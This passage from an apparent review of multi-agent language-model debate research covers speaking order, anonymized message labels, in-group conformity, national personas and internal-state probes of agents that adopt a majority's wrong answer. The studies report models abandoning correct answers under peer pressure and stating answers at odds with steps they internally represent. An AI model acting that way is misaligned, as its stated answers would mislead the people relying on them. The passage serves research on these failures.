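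In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found that speaking order had an effect, but that it faded. Their agents were a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral American, normally all running on Llama 3.2. Each made an opening statement, took part in ten rounds of debate and made a closing statement. The two partisans were told to influence the neutral agent. Another model scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition about the topic.

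The researchers tried all six possible speaking orders for the three agents. Order significantly affected average attitudes in debates on abortion (P = 0.00017), climate change (P = 0.000035) and gun violence (P = 0.010), mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. All the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

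Bandaru and colleagues don't report how large the early differences were, and small P-values don't measure size. In their main experiments, they had the neutral agent speak first so that neither partisan would have an early advantage.

### Why the advantage lasted in one study and faded in the other

One likely reason is that the partisans kept disagreeing. The agents in *When Order Matters* had no assigned position, so once the weak agents accepted the strong agent's answer, none of them still argued for their own. In a pilot, agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round, so a longer debate would probably not have removed the first speaker's advantage. The partisans, by contrast, had a side to defend for ten rounds. By the end, every agent had read both sides' arguments many times, and it mattered less which side had spoken first.

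The outcomes also differed in kind. A slight early push can reverse a two-to-one vote and so change the group's answer. The political debates had no vote, and a slight push would move an attitude score only a little.

Another possibility is that the political debates tended to end in the same place regardless of who opened. Across the study, Republican agents moved toward the Democrats' positions, while Democrats and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. Bandaru and colleagues attribute this to the models' own leanings. If those leanings eventually outweigh the opening speaker's influence, the effect of speaking order will fade, but Republican agents will still move toward the Democrats' positions.

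The closing statement may have contributed too. The researchers measured how far agents returned to their original attitudes at the end:

R = (M − F) / (M − O)

O is the agent's attitude in its opening statement, M is its average attitude over the middle rounds, and F is its final attitude. R is 1 if the agent returns to its opening attitude, 0 if it stays at its mid-debate average, and negative if it moves even further from its opening attitude. For Republican agents, R averaged −2.18 when the prompt announced the closing statement and −0.03 when the debate stopped after an ordinary round. The announcement made these agents move further from their opening attitudes, usually toward the Democrats.

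A few debates could account for much of the −2.18, because R becomes very large when M and O are nearly equal. The effect of speaking order had disappeared by the concluding remarks, but the announcement of those remarks also changed agents' attitudes. Comparing the six orders in the tenth round, before the announcement, would show whether the effect had already faded.

### Two formats for everyday dilemmas

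Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared sequential and simultaneous discussion in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They had presented an earlier version as *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*. They took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most.

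GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to either ask for more information or decide whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault. They debated in pairs until they agreed or had completed four rounds. Their instructions were to put finding the correct verdict first and not to switch to a wrong one just to reach consensus.

In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas with GPT-4.1 and 34.1% with Gemini, and Gemini did so in 41.2% with GPT-4.1 and 33.3% with Claude. These percentages are hard to reconcile with some of the paper's other figures. For example, only 29.0% of the debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement after the first round. Even so, the difference between GPT-4.1 and the other two models is too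 large to doubt.

In the sequential format, GPT-4.1 readily followed Claude's verdict. Nearly 90% of their debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. When the two models answered simultaneously, their first verdicts matched in 66.1% of dilemmas. Reading Claude's verdict therefore made GPT-4.1 much more likely to agree, while reading GPT-4.1's verdict apparently made Claude less likely to agree.

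GPT-4.1 also revised its verdicts more often in the sequential format, but revision rates leave out much of its conformity. An agent that adopts its partner's verdict in its first message has no earlier verdict to revise. The transcript would look as if the two agents had agreed from the start, much as it would if the Indian agent never said "stay".

To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a model in which each possible verdict v gets a score:

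Score(v) = B + I × (1 if v was the agent's previous verdict, otherwise 0) + P × (number of times v appeared in earlier rounds) + W × (number of times v has appeared in this round)

B covers the model's general preferences and the particular dilemma. A higher score means a higher probability of choosing v. The table shows the coefficients as odds ratios, so a value of 2 means the odds of choosing v double.

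| Model | It was the agent's own last verdict | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already given. But when it had not yet answered in the current round, each earlier speaker who chose a verdict multiplied its odds of choosing the same one by about nine, and two who agreed multiplied them by about 85. Speakers in the same round had almost no effect on Claude. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to avoid verdicts it had just read, with an odds ratio of about 0.5.

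These differences make it risky to give general advice about speaking order. An Indian persona running on GPT-4.1 would benefit greatly from answering before it read the other agents' answers, while one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet might lose little by waiting. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once and caution that newer reasoning models may behave differently.

Speaking order sometimes affected the final verdict as well. In three-way debates, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with the other party at fault when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the first speaker's lasting advantage found in *When Order Matters* was not limited to factual questions. These debates also ended as soon as the agents agreed, so an early advantage had no later rounds in which to fade.

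Agents that came to agree on a verdict also gave more similar reasons for it. Another model listed up to five values in each explanation, and the researchers divided the number of values two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. In debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that began with disagreement, this overlap rose from 0.345 to 0.453 when the two ended in agreement, but only from 0.286 to 0.304 when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty when they changed their verdicts. If the Indian agent did the same, it might switch to "go" and defend that answer on the grounds of personal autonomy, so its original reasons would disappear along with its original answer.

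Instructions changed how readily the agents agreed. When the researchers told them to prioritize convincing their opponent, the share of simultaneous debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%. When the researchers told them to weigh consensus and correctness equally, the share fell to 6.2%. GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible of the three models under the second instruction.

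### Giving a minority agent its turn

The simplest way to help a minority agent is to let it speak first. A designer who doesn't know which agent disagrees may have to ask each one privately beforehand. If an agent manages the discussion, it also needs instructions about whom to call on. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 151 debate designs, found that 17.2% had a leader coordinating things like turns and speakers.

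On cultural questions, the only evidence that speaking first helps an agent's view comes from Baltaji and colleagues, who found that opening speakers influenced the group's answer more than the other agents did. But a chat manager chose the speaking order, and the researchers did not repeat the same debate with a different opener. Some openers also abandoned their private view before anyone else had spoken, so speaking first did not help those views.

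This problem may not be limited to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the dilemma study, Gemini blamed the other party in about 51% of dilemmas in its first simultaneous verdict, before reading anything from its partner. When it judged the same dilemmas alone, under a prompt that didn't mention a debate, it did so in only about 27%. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. A designer who wants the minority agent's private answer to reach the group could therefore post that answer word for word as the first message, instead of asking the agent to write a new one.

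Letting the minority agent speak first also favors one view over the others. If the Canadian agent also disagreed with the majority, but for a different reason, only one of the two dissenters could speak first. Rotating the first speaker evens out the advantage only over many questions. In a group of five, the Indian agent would open one debate in five and have no special protection in the other four.

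A more thorough version of rotation runs the same debate five times, with a different agent opening each time. If the group answers "stay" only when the Indian agent opens, the designer learns that the result depends on the order and can report both answers. This takes five times as much computation, and nobody seems to have tried it on cultural questions. Bandaru and colleagues came closest by testing six speaking orders, but their personas differed in political affiliation, not nationality.

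Several experiments on culture have had agents answer simultaneously, but none has tested this as a remedy. Tan and colleagues let their agents read only answers from previous rounds. Xu and colleagues did the same, and their groups of agents still became less diverse after one round. Simultaneous answering can therefore ensure that every agent answers once without influence from the others, but it doesn't prevent them from converging afterward. Neither team ran a sequential version for comparison, so we don't know whether taking turns would have reduced diversity more.

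A direct test would use questions on which one country's usual answer differs from that of the other four. The same five personas would discuss each question three times: with that country's agent speaking first, with it speaking last, and with all five answering simultaneously. Collecting private answers before and after each discussion would show whether speaking order affected how often the agent kept its view or only how often it stated that view in the discussion.

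## Hiding or showing who said what

A designer chooses how to label messages as well as how to order them. The Indian agent might read its own earlier answer under the words "your most recent opinion" and the other four under "other agents' opinions", or it might read all five in one unmarked list. Each answer might also carry the nationality of the agent that gave it. A designer can hide the nationalities and still mark which answer is the agent's own. But in a group with one agent per country, a designer can't show the nationalities and hide which answer is the agent's own, because an agent that can identify itself as Indian will also identify the answer marked "India" as its own.

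Researchers have studied the two kinds of label separately, using questions that had correct answers and no connection with culture.

### Agents that can't tell which answer is theirs

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, gave groups of five agents questions about science, medicine, everyday events and school mathematics. The agents in each group all used the same open-weight model. After answering alone, each agent read its own answer and one other agent's, then answered again. The standard prompt showed which answer was the agent's own. The anonymized prompt labeled them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order. The agent's earlier answer stayed in the prompt, so anonymizing hid only which answer was its own.

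The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed, and measured how often the agent moved and how often it stayed:

Conformity = P(new answer = peer's previous answer | the two previous answers differed)

Obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | the two previous answers differed)

The two rates can add up to less than 1 because an agent may switch to a third answer. For an agent with a minority view, obstinacy is the rate at which that view survives the round.

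To explain these rates, Choi, Zhu and Li assume that an agent attaches a belief mass to every possible answer, and picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total mass. When the agent reads the two answers, it adds a weight w_self to the mass of the answer it gave and a weight w_peer to the mass of the answer its peer gave. If α_self and α_peer are the two masses before reading, and T is the total mass afterward, then

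Conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / T

Obstinacy = (α_self + w_self) / T

Conformity − Obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T

The belief term, α_peer − α_self, depends on the agent's beliefs before it reads anything. The identity term, w_peer − w_self, is the extra weight the agent gives an answer because it came from another agent. An agent that can't tell which answer is its own has no basis for weighting them differently, so the identity term should become 0. The belief term should average out to 0 across agents on the same model, since both agents in a pair are equally likely to hold the answer the model favors.

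Anonymization had the predicted effect for most of the five models, as these examples show:

| Model and questions | Obstinacy, labelled | Obstinacy, anonymized | Gap, labelled | Gap, anonymized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, medicine | 0.192 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen-7B, everyday events | 0.240 | 0.516 | 0.507 | −0.032 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 0.382 | 0.473 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama-8B, medicine | 0.392 | 0.549 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
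| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.535 | 0.459 | −0.302 | −0.157 |

When Qwen-32B agents answering medical questions from the exam collection MMLU knew which answer was theirs, they adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time (conformity) and kept their own 19% of the time (obstinacy). When they didn't know, the rates were 51% and 49%. Hiding the labels therefore reduced the gap between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 to 0.024. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, labels made agents lean further toward the peer. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which kept its own mathematics answers less often when it couldn't recognize them, so anonymization would make a stubborn dissenter less likely to keep its answer.

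### What a gap near zero means

Hiding the labels would have shrunk the gap even if agents had not begun to weigh arguments by their content, as Choi, Zhu and Li infer they had from the smaller gap. A language model's only record of its earlier answer is the text in its prompt, so without labels the answers of two copies of one model are interchangeable. An agent that chose between them at random would also have an average gap of zero.

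The agents' responses to right and wrong answers provide better evidence. With anonymization, Qwen-32B agents that had answered a medical question correctly were 64.3% less likely to switch to a wrong answer after meeting a peer who had one. Agents with wrong answers were only 14.9% less likely to accept a correction. Most other combinations showed the same tendency, though debate accuracy hardly changed.

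One published transcript is about a baby with persistent diarrhea. A Llama-8B agent had correctly blamed a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued that milk sugar was the problem, but chose the answer letter for fructose intolerance, apparently by mistake. In the labelled debate, the agent repeated its correct reasoning, noted that its peer also suspected milk sugar, and switched to the peer's wrong letter. In the anonymized debate, it read the same two answers and kept its correct answer.

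The two prompts differed in answer order and instructions as well as labels. The labelled prompt always gave the agent's own answer first and the peer's second, followed directly by an instruction to "consider these agents' opinions". The anonymized prompt gave the answers in random order, and its instruction covered both. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that answers later in a list have more influence, so some of the apparent deference to peers may be due to the peer's answer coming last. Shuffling the answers while keeping the labels would have measured the effect of order.

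### Anonymity and the weight of numbers

Even if anonymization removes any preference agents have for or against their own answers, a majority can still win by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that the Indian agent starts with a belief mass of 3 on "stay" and 1 on "go", so it answers "stay" three times in four when alone. The table applies the researchers' update rule to several situations, always giving the agent's own answer a weight of 1.

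| What the agent reads besides its own answer | Mass on "stay" | Mass on "go" | Chance of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "go", with a weight of 1 | 4 | 2 | 4/6 |
| One "go", with a weight of 4 | 4 | 5 | 4/9 |
| Four "go", each with a weight of 1 | 4 | 5 | 4/9 |
| Three "go" and one "stay", each with a weight of 1 | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |

An agent with equal weights keeps its answer with probability 4/6 against one opponent, and switches to the opponents' answer with probability 5/9 against four. A single opponent whose answer counts four times as much has the same effect as four opponents, but anonymization would help only against the single opponent.

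The formula for several peers in the appendix to *When Identity Skews Debate* gives the same result. If n_D peers disagree with the agent, n_A peers agree with it, and each peer's answer has weight w, the identity term becomes

(n_D − n_A) × w − w_self

With four opponents, no allies and all weights equal to 1, this term is 4 − 1 = 3. The belief term is 1 − 3 = −2 and the total mass is 9, so the gap is (−2 + 3)/9 = 1/9, the difference between 5/9 and 4/9. Choi, Zhu and Li call the first term "identity-driven bias", although it doesn't depend on anyone's identity when the weights are equal. They note that it includes a bandwagon effect, which grows with the number of opponents.

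The fractions illustrate the logic and don't predict what real agents do. If labels doubled the weight of each peer's answer in this example, the gap would grow by 0.19 with one opponent and by 0.27 with four. But on all four sets of questions, the labels made less difference when Qwen-7B faced four disagreeing peers than when it faced one. This result doesn't support the main text's claim that identity bias can compound as the number of peers increases. The researchers conclude that the weights depend on the situation, for example on how many answers an agent has to read. The effect of the labels was, however, larger in the second round of debate than in the first.

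A national persona might help an agent keep its answer even without labels showing who said what, because the Indian agent could recognize "stay" as the answer that suits its instructions. The nearest test gave agents roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer for the medical questions. In the anonymized debates, conformity was slightly higher than obstinacy, by 0.055 to 0.083 for the three models tested. Obstinacy would have been higher if the roles had drawn agents back to their own earlier answers. But a programmer has no particular reason to favor one diagnosis, and an Indian persona may well have more influence on an answer about duty to parents.

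The researchers also used these groups to test whether anonymity keeps agents from deferring to an expert. Anonymity lowered the rate at which agents adopted the doctor's answer from 52% to 35%, and the rate for a general-purpose assistant from 64% to 43%, a drop of about a third in each case. These percentages could come from samples as small as 23 for the doctor (12 falling to 8) and 14 for the assistant (9 falling to 6). More importantly, the published prompts label each message only as the agent's own or another agent's. Unless the researchers changed the prompts for this test, they never identified which peer was the doctor, so the agents couldn't have deferred to it as an expert.

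### Majorities from the agent's own group and from another

Soffer and colleagues showed twelve models what kind of participant had given the answers they read. Each model had already answered the question correctly on its own, in a separate conversation. It then saw seven participants all give the same wrong answer, as a letter without reasons. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science exams and logic puzzles.

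In the labelled trials, the researchers added a sentence that assigned the model to a group and put a group label beside each participant's answer. They used three pairs of groups and repeated everything with models that had to explain their reasoning before answering. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
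| Unlabelled participants | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own color group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other color group | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Models of another family | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Own group, average | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group, average | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Conformity rose a little when the majority was labelled as the model's own group and fell by nearly half when it was labelled as another group. Models resisted the other color group most, although the names "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had no meaning. A majority labelled as human was the exception, with about as much influence as an unlabelled one. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to take human opinions seriously, or that models already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human.

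When models reasoned before answering, their conformity to unlabelled participants halved and the labels had less effect. On average, they still followed their own group 2.4 percentage points more often than another group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.0011). Only the comparisons with unlabelled participants lost significance. These results don't quite support the researchers' claim that, with reasoning, it stops mattering who holds the wrong consensus.

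An ally's effect also depended on labels. When seven AI assistants gave the wrong answer, the model followed them in 17.4% of trials. When one of the seven was instead labelled human and gave the correct answer, the model followed the other six in 20.0%. When the models reasoned first, a human ally no longer increased conformity on average. An ally from the model's own group still reduced conformity to a majority from another group, from 5.6% to 3.9%. If this carried over to nationalities, a second Indian agent would help the first keep its answer against a foreign majority, while a Nigerian agent that also said "stay" would help little.

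Without group labels, having one ally did not change conformity on average. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while those with 7 to 14 billion conformed slightly more. The smaller models gave up the wrong answer only as its supporters lost their majority, as though they were counting votes like the agent in the illustration.

A label can also suggest that a group deserves trust. Soffer and colleagues described some participants as certified for safety and others as uncertified, without telling the model which it was. The models followed a certified majority in 19.6% of trials and an uncertified one in 6.2%, though certification had no bearing on the questions. A nationality could signal either membership or standing, and the two may conflict. An Indian agent might give less weight to four foreign agents because they are outsiders, or defer to them because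 its model associates their countries with authority.

### The same experiment with students

Soffer and colleagues modelled their design on an experiment with people that Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) reported in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*. InThinking's summary for students, *Abrams et al (1990)*, gives the details. Fifty psychology students did Asch's line task alongside three accomplices, whom the experimenter introduced as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. The accomplices gave a wrong answer on nine trials. Some participants answered aloud after the accomplices, and others wrote down their answers where the accomplices couldn't see. The percentages below are the average number of conforming answers divided by nine.

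| Accomplices | Answers aloud | Answers in private |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 58% | 33% |
| Ancient history students | 8% | 26% |

The accomplices' subject made a difference of 50 percentage points in public and seven in private, and the private difference was not statistically significant. Each condition had only about a dozen students, so the exact figures could easily have been different, but the contrast between public and private is large.

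Soffer and colleagues compare the 58% and 8% with a rate of 32%, which they describe as the students' conformity without group labels. According to InThinking, 32% is the overall rate for all four conditions, and every participant knew which subject the accomplices studied. The students' results therefore can't show whether being in the same group as the accomplices raised conformity or being in a different group lowered it. The difference between 58% and 8% can still be compared with the models' gap between own and other groups, which was 9.1 percentage points without reasoning.

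The students' answers also suggest that resistance to outsiders may be mostly for show. Students facing the history students went along with the wrong answer less often aloud (8%) than in private (26%). An Indian agent might likewise stick to its view in front of four foreigners and then tell an interviewer that the woman should go. Soffer and colleagues collected only one answer from each model under pressure, so they couldn't detect such a difference.

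### From blue and green to Indian and Swedish

Their results give some reason to show nationalities, because the four agents saying "go" all come from other countries and models yielded less to outsiders. But it isn't clear that a model would treat a Swede, a German, a Canadian and an Australian as a single group of outsiders, as it treated seven members of Group Green. All five agents are also AI assistants, and the models followed other AI assistants more than any other group. Baltaji and colleagues' opening speakers knew the others' nationalities and still moved toward the rest of the group before anyone else had spoken, which is evidence against resistance to outsiders.

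Personas that convey more than a color seem to affect whom agents follow. *From Single to Societal* gave agents personas of different genders and races, and found that they agreed more with a partner who had the same persona and conformed less to personas from advantaged groups. The differences could be small. In one comparison chosen for its contrast, agents playing a man adopted a woman's view in 78.8% of cases, and agents playing a trans woman adopted a non-binary person's view in 71.8%. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) gave each agent one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. According to Soffer and colleagues' review, agents were more likely to adopt a wrong answer from the similar peer.

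The closest test of hidden against visible nationalities used ratings of written statements, not a discussion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics, all written by language models. The four models saw each statement without a source and also with various sources, including "a person from China", "a person from France" and "a person from the USA".

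When no source was given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points over all topics and 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2 dropped by 14.2 points, Mistral by 4.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.6, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance. A simple preference for one's own side can't explain why the Chinese model's agreement fell the most, unless the model did not treat China as its own side.

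One of DeepSeek's ratings suggests a different explanation. DeepSeek rated a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China". According to its reasoning, a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model was apparently rating both the opinion and how well it suited the source's nationality.

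This would be a serious problem in a cultural discussion. Readers could accept "she should stay" from the Indian agent because it fits their idea of India, and dismiss "she should go" from the same agent, although many people in India would say so. Showing an agent's nationality might then make its country's stereotypical view more likely to survive the discussion and the country's other views less likely to. Germani and Spitale's models worked alone, rating statements, and had no position to give up, so their results don't show how often this would happen among agents.

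People may react to labels differently from agents. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants debated with a model labelled with a nationality. They reported less human-like trust in the model when the label was foreign, but the label had no detectable effect on how they argued or how far the model persuaded them. People's reports about a label are evidently a poor guide to how much it affects them, and the same could be true of agents.

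### What a reader loses when nationalities disappear

Hiding nationalities would prevent agents from reacting to them, but readers of the result need to know them. "Four of the five participants think she should go" sounds like a vote on a common question. When readers can see that the four represent Sweden, Germany, Canada and Australia, they can ask what those opinions have to do with a family in India. Without the nationalities, a majority created by the designer's choice of countries looks like evidence about the right answer.

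An agent's nationality also affects how to interpret a statement such as "the neighbors would blame her for leaving". An agent that represents India purports to describe what people there would experience, while the Canadian agent is guessing about another society. But neither agent has first-hand experience, and if both run on the same backbone model, the Indian one has no more information about India than the Canadian one. The label shows only whom the designer assigned the agent to represent, so a reader should not treat the agent's statement as testimony.

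Other agents may also need to know who is speaking, if the agents know different things. In Pappu and colleagues' experiment, groups were much better at choosing a student president when they knew which agent was informed about each candidate. If only one agent had access to Indian survey data, hiding its nationality could lead the others to ignore the best source in the group. The case for showing who is speaking is therefore stronger for questions of fact about a country than for questions of opinion, where deferring to a national representative can mean deferring to a stereotype.

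Nobody seems to have run the same cultural discussion both with nationalities shown and with them hidden. In Baltaji et al.'s debates, the agents always knew each other's nationalities, and Tan et al. and Xu et al. labelled answers by culture throughout. The agents in Ki et al.'s etiquette debates had no nationalities. Nobody has tested Choi, Zhu and Li's method with national personas either.

Such an experiment would need at least three versions of each discussion: one with all the labels, one that marks only the agent's own earlier answer, and one with no labels. A fourth version could swap the nationalities on the messages, for instance by attributing the Swedish agent's "go" to a second Indian. If the Indian agent then gave way more often to the same words, the cause would be the nationality label rather than the argument. The order of the answers would have to vary in the same way in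 every version, so that the effect of the labels isn't mixed with the effect of position, as it is in Choi, Zhu and Li's prompts.

A designer can keep nationalities out of the messages that agents exchange, record them separately, and restore them in the report to the user. This adds no expense, and the user still learns which answer represented which country. However, the agents won't be fully anonymous to each other, because their arguments often reveal their nationalities. If one agent writes that its parents expect their eldest child to live with them in Chennai, the others can infer its nationality without a label, and deleting the sentence would remove its reason for answering "stay".

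## Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer

Anonymization keeps an agent's earlier answer in its prompt but hides who gave it. A designer can also omit that answer, so that the agent reads the others' answers but not its own. The Indian agent would then have only its persona to lead it to answer "stay" again.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested the effect of removing an agent's earlier answer, using factual questions and agents without personas. They also examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority for traces of their original answer.

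### With and without the earlier answer

Each question takes two steps to answer. In the researchers' example, the agent must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia, a church in Barcelona, stands. It needs to identify the country as Spain to answer "Madrid", but it never has to write "Spain". The researchers used only facts for which the model knew both steps, which made up between 3% and 9% of a collection of more than 45,000.

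The agent first answered each question alone, and only the questions it got right went on to the next round. There, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer without reasons, and a moderator then asked the agent for its answer. In one version, the agent could see its first answer. In another, it saw the words "(answer submitted)" instead. In a third, it had no earlier turn in the discussion and answered for the first time after its peers. The table shows how often agents gave the peers' wrong answer.

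| Model | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden | No earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Hiding an agent's earlier answer turned Qwen3.5-4B from the most resistant of the four models into the least. The effect on Gemma was much smaller, and Llama instead gave in more often when it could see its earlier answer. Llama was also the only model prompted in chat format, with the peers' statements inside a user's message. A model trained to accept users' corrections might treat its own visible answer as a mistake to fix, but the difference could also come from the model itself.

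The visible and hidden versions differ only in the text of the agent's first turn. Removing that text takes away both a reminder of the agent's own position and the only mention of Madrid, leaving the prompt with three statements for Rome and none for Madrid. A version in which another agent says "Madrid" would show whether the agent was holding on to its own answer or just benefiting from seeing the right one.

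In Choi, Zhu and Li's debates, agents could always read both their own earlier answer and their peer's, but labelling an answer as the agent's own usually made the agent lean further toward its peer. An agent might therefore resist its peer best when it can see its earlier answer without a label, but neither experiment compared all three arrangements (hidden, visible without a label, and visible with one).

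In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had already found that a model is less likely to change an answer it can see. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. It changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. When the first choice was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, the model never changed its answer. These prompts also put the advice in a user's message, so the chat format alone probably doesn't explain Llama's result.

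How the peers argued also mattered. In another version of Ni and Zou's experiment, with the agent's answer visible, the peers first named a wrong country and then its capital, which persuaded 97% of Llama agents, 52% of Gemma agents and 49% of Qwen3.6-27B agents. When the peers named the right country but a wrong capital, the figures fell to 8%, 24% and 6%. Peers may be less likely to change an agent's answer when they accept its premise than when they replace it. The comparison can't establish this, though, because naming the right country also helps the agent find the right capital.

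### Reading a step that nobody wrote

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it produces a long list of numbers for the current position in the text, and it converts the last layer's list into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers can also convert an earlier layer's list into scores to see which tokens rank highly before the model produces its output.

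A simple way to do this, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion directly to the earlier list. Ni and Zou mainly used the Jacobian lens, which first allows for what the remaining layers usually do:

Scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, and J describes how a small change in that list changes the last layer's list, on average over ordinary text. The norm step rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to convert its final list into token scores.

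At the point where an agent was about to write "Rome", the researchers would check whether "Spain" ranked among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They would then make the same check for an unrelated country that nobody had brought up, and subtract. If "Spain" was in the top 100 in 90% of readings and the unrelated country in 5%, the score would be 0.85. These are the scores for agents that gave in:

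| Model | Logit lens, answer visible | Jacobian lens, answer visible | Jacobian lens, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that gave the majority's answer often still represented the unwritten step toward their original answer. The 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B comes from only 54 agents, because few of that model's agents switched to the majority's answer when they could see their earlier one.

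The Sagrada Familia question illustrates the method but isn't a typical case of giving in. Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma and Llama never gave in on questions about capitals. Most agents that gave in were answering other kinds of question, such as which country a person was born in, where the unwritten step is the city of birth.

Llama's 0.03 doesn't show that its agents had dropped the step. In a separate check, a coordinator told agents which answer to report, whatever they believed. Although nobody had tried to persuade them, Qwen3.5-4B agents scored 0.25 and the other models' agents at most 0.04. An agent that only has to repeat an answer may not work out its own. Llama also scored higher in free debates among three copies of the model, where 29 agents that had switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one averaged 0.20, even with their earlier answers in view.

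### Representing a fact is not believing it

Ni and Zou call these agents "silent dissenters" but stress that the dissent is a represented premise, not a belief. The question stays in the prompt, so an agent can work out "Spain" again each time it reads about the Sagrada Familia. The scores with the earlier answer hidden support this explanation. So do the scores of agents that had never answered before, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.50. The agents were still computing a step toward the right answer while they wrote a different one, but they may have had no lasting commitment to the right answer.

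Agents that gave in also represented the step behind the peers' answer ("Italy" in the example). The smaller Qwen model scored 0.40 on this measure, the larger one 0.16, and Gemma 0.21. Representing "Spain" therefore doesn't show that an agent still secretly supports Madrid, since by the same reasoning representing "Italy" would show that it sincerely supports Rome.

The researchers also tested whether the original step could still affect the answer. They shifted the agent's internal numbers in the direction of that step and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. At the most effective strength, this happened in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they used an unrelated step. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and Gemma and Llama showed no such effect. This is good evidence for a usable trace of the original answer in Qwen3.5-4B, but the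 evidence for the other models is weak, particularly because the researchers chose the best strength after seeing the results.

A country determines its capital, so finding "Spain" inside the model reveals which answer it was heading toward, but no cultural value determines "stay" in this way. Suppose a researcher found that "duty" ranked highly just as the Indian agent wrote "go". The model might only associate India and ageing parents with duty, and the same word could rank highly in the Canadian agent after it had read the Indian agent's arguments. The high ranking could reflect a stereotype in the backbone model and give little evidence about whether the persona had kept its view.

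Internal readings also wouldn't make a good substitute for votes. In the first round of the free debates, the most common stated answer was right at least as often as the most common answer read from inside the agents. With Qwen3.5-4B, for example, the stated answer was right 76% of the time and the internal one 71%. A designer who wants to know what an agent would say without the group can collect private answers, which doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers.

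### What stating an answer does

Some language-model services report the probability of each possible next token, which gives a simpler measure of how firmly an agent holds its answer. Qian used these probabilities in debates between pairs of recent models without national personas. Just before an agent took its turn, Qian sent it the same discussion in a separate request, asked for a single letter, and recorded the probability of every option on the survey question. These replies never entered the debate.

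A further request showed the agent its own earlier statement and asked how far it still agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). If p(k) is the probability of rating k, the expected rating is

Rating = Σ k × p(k)

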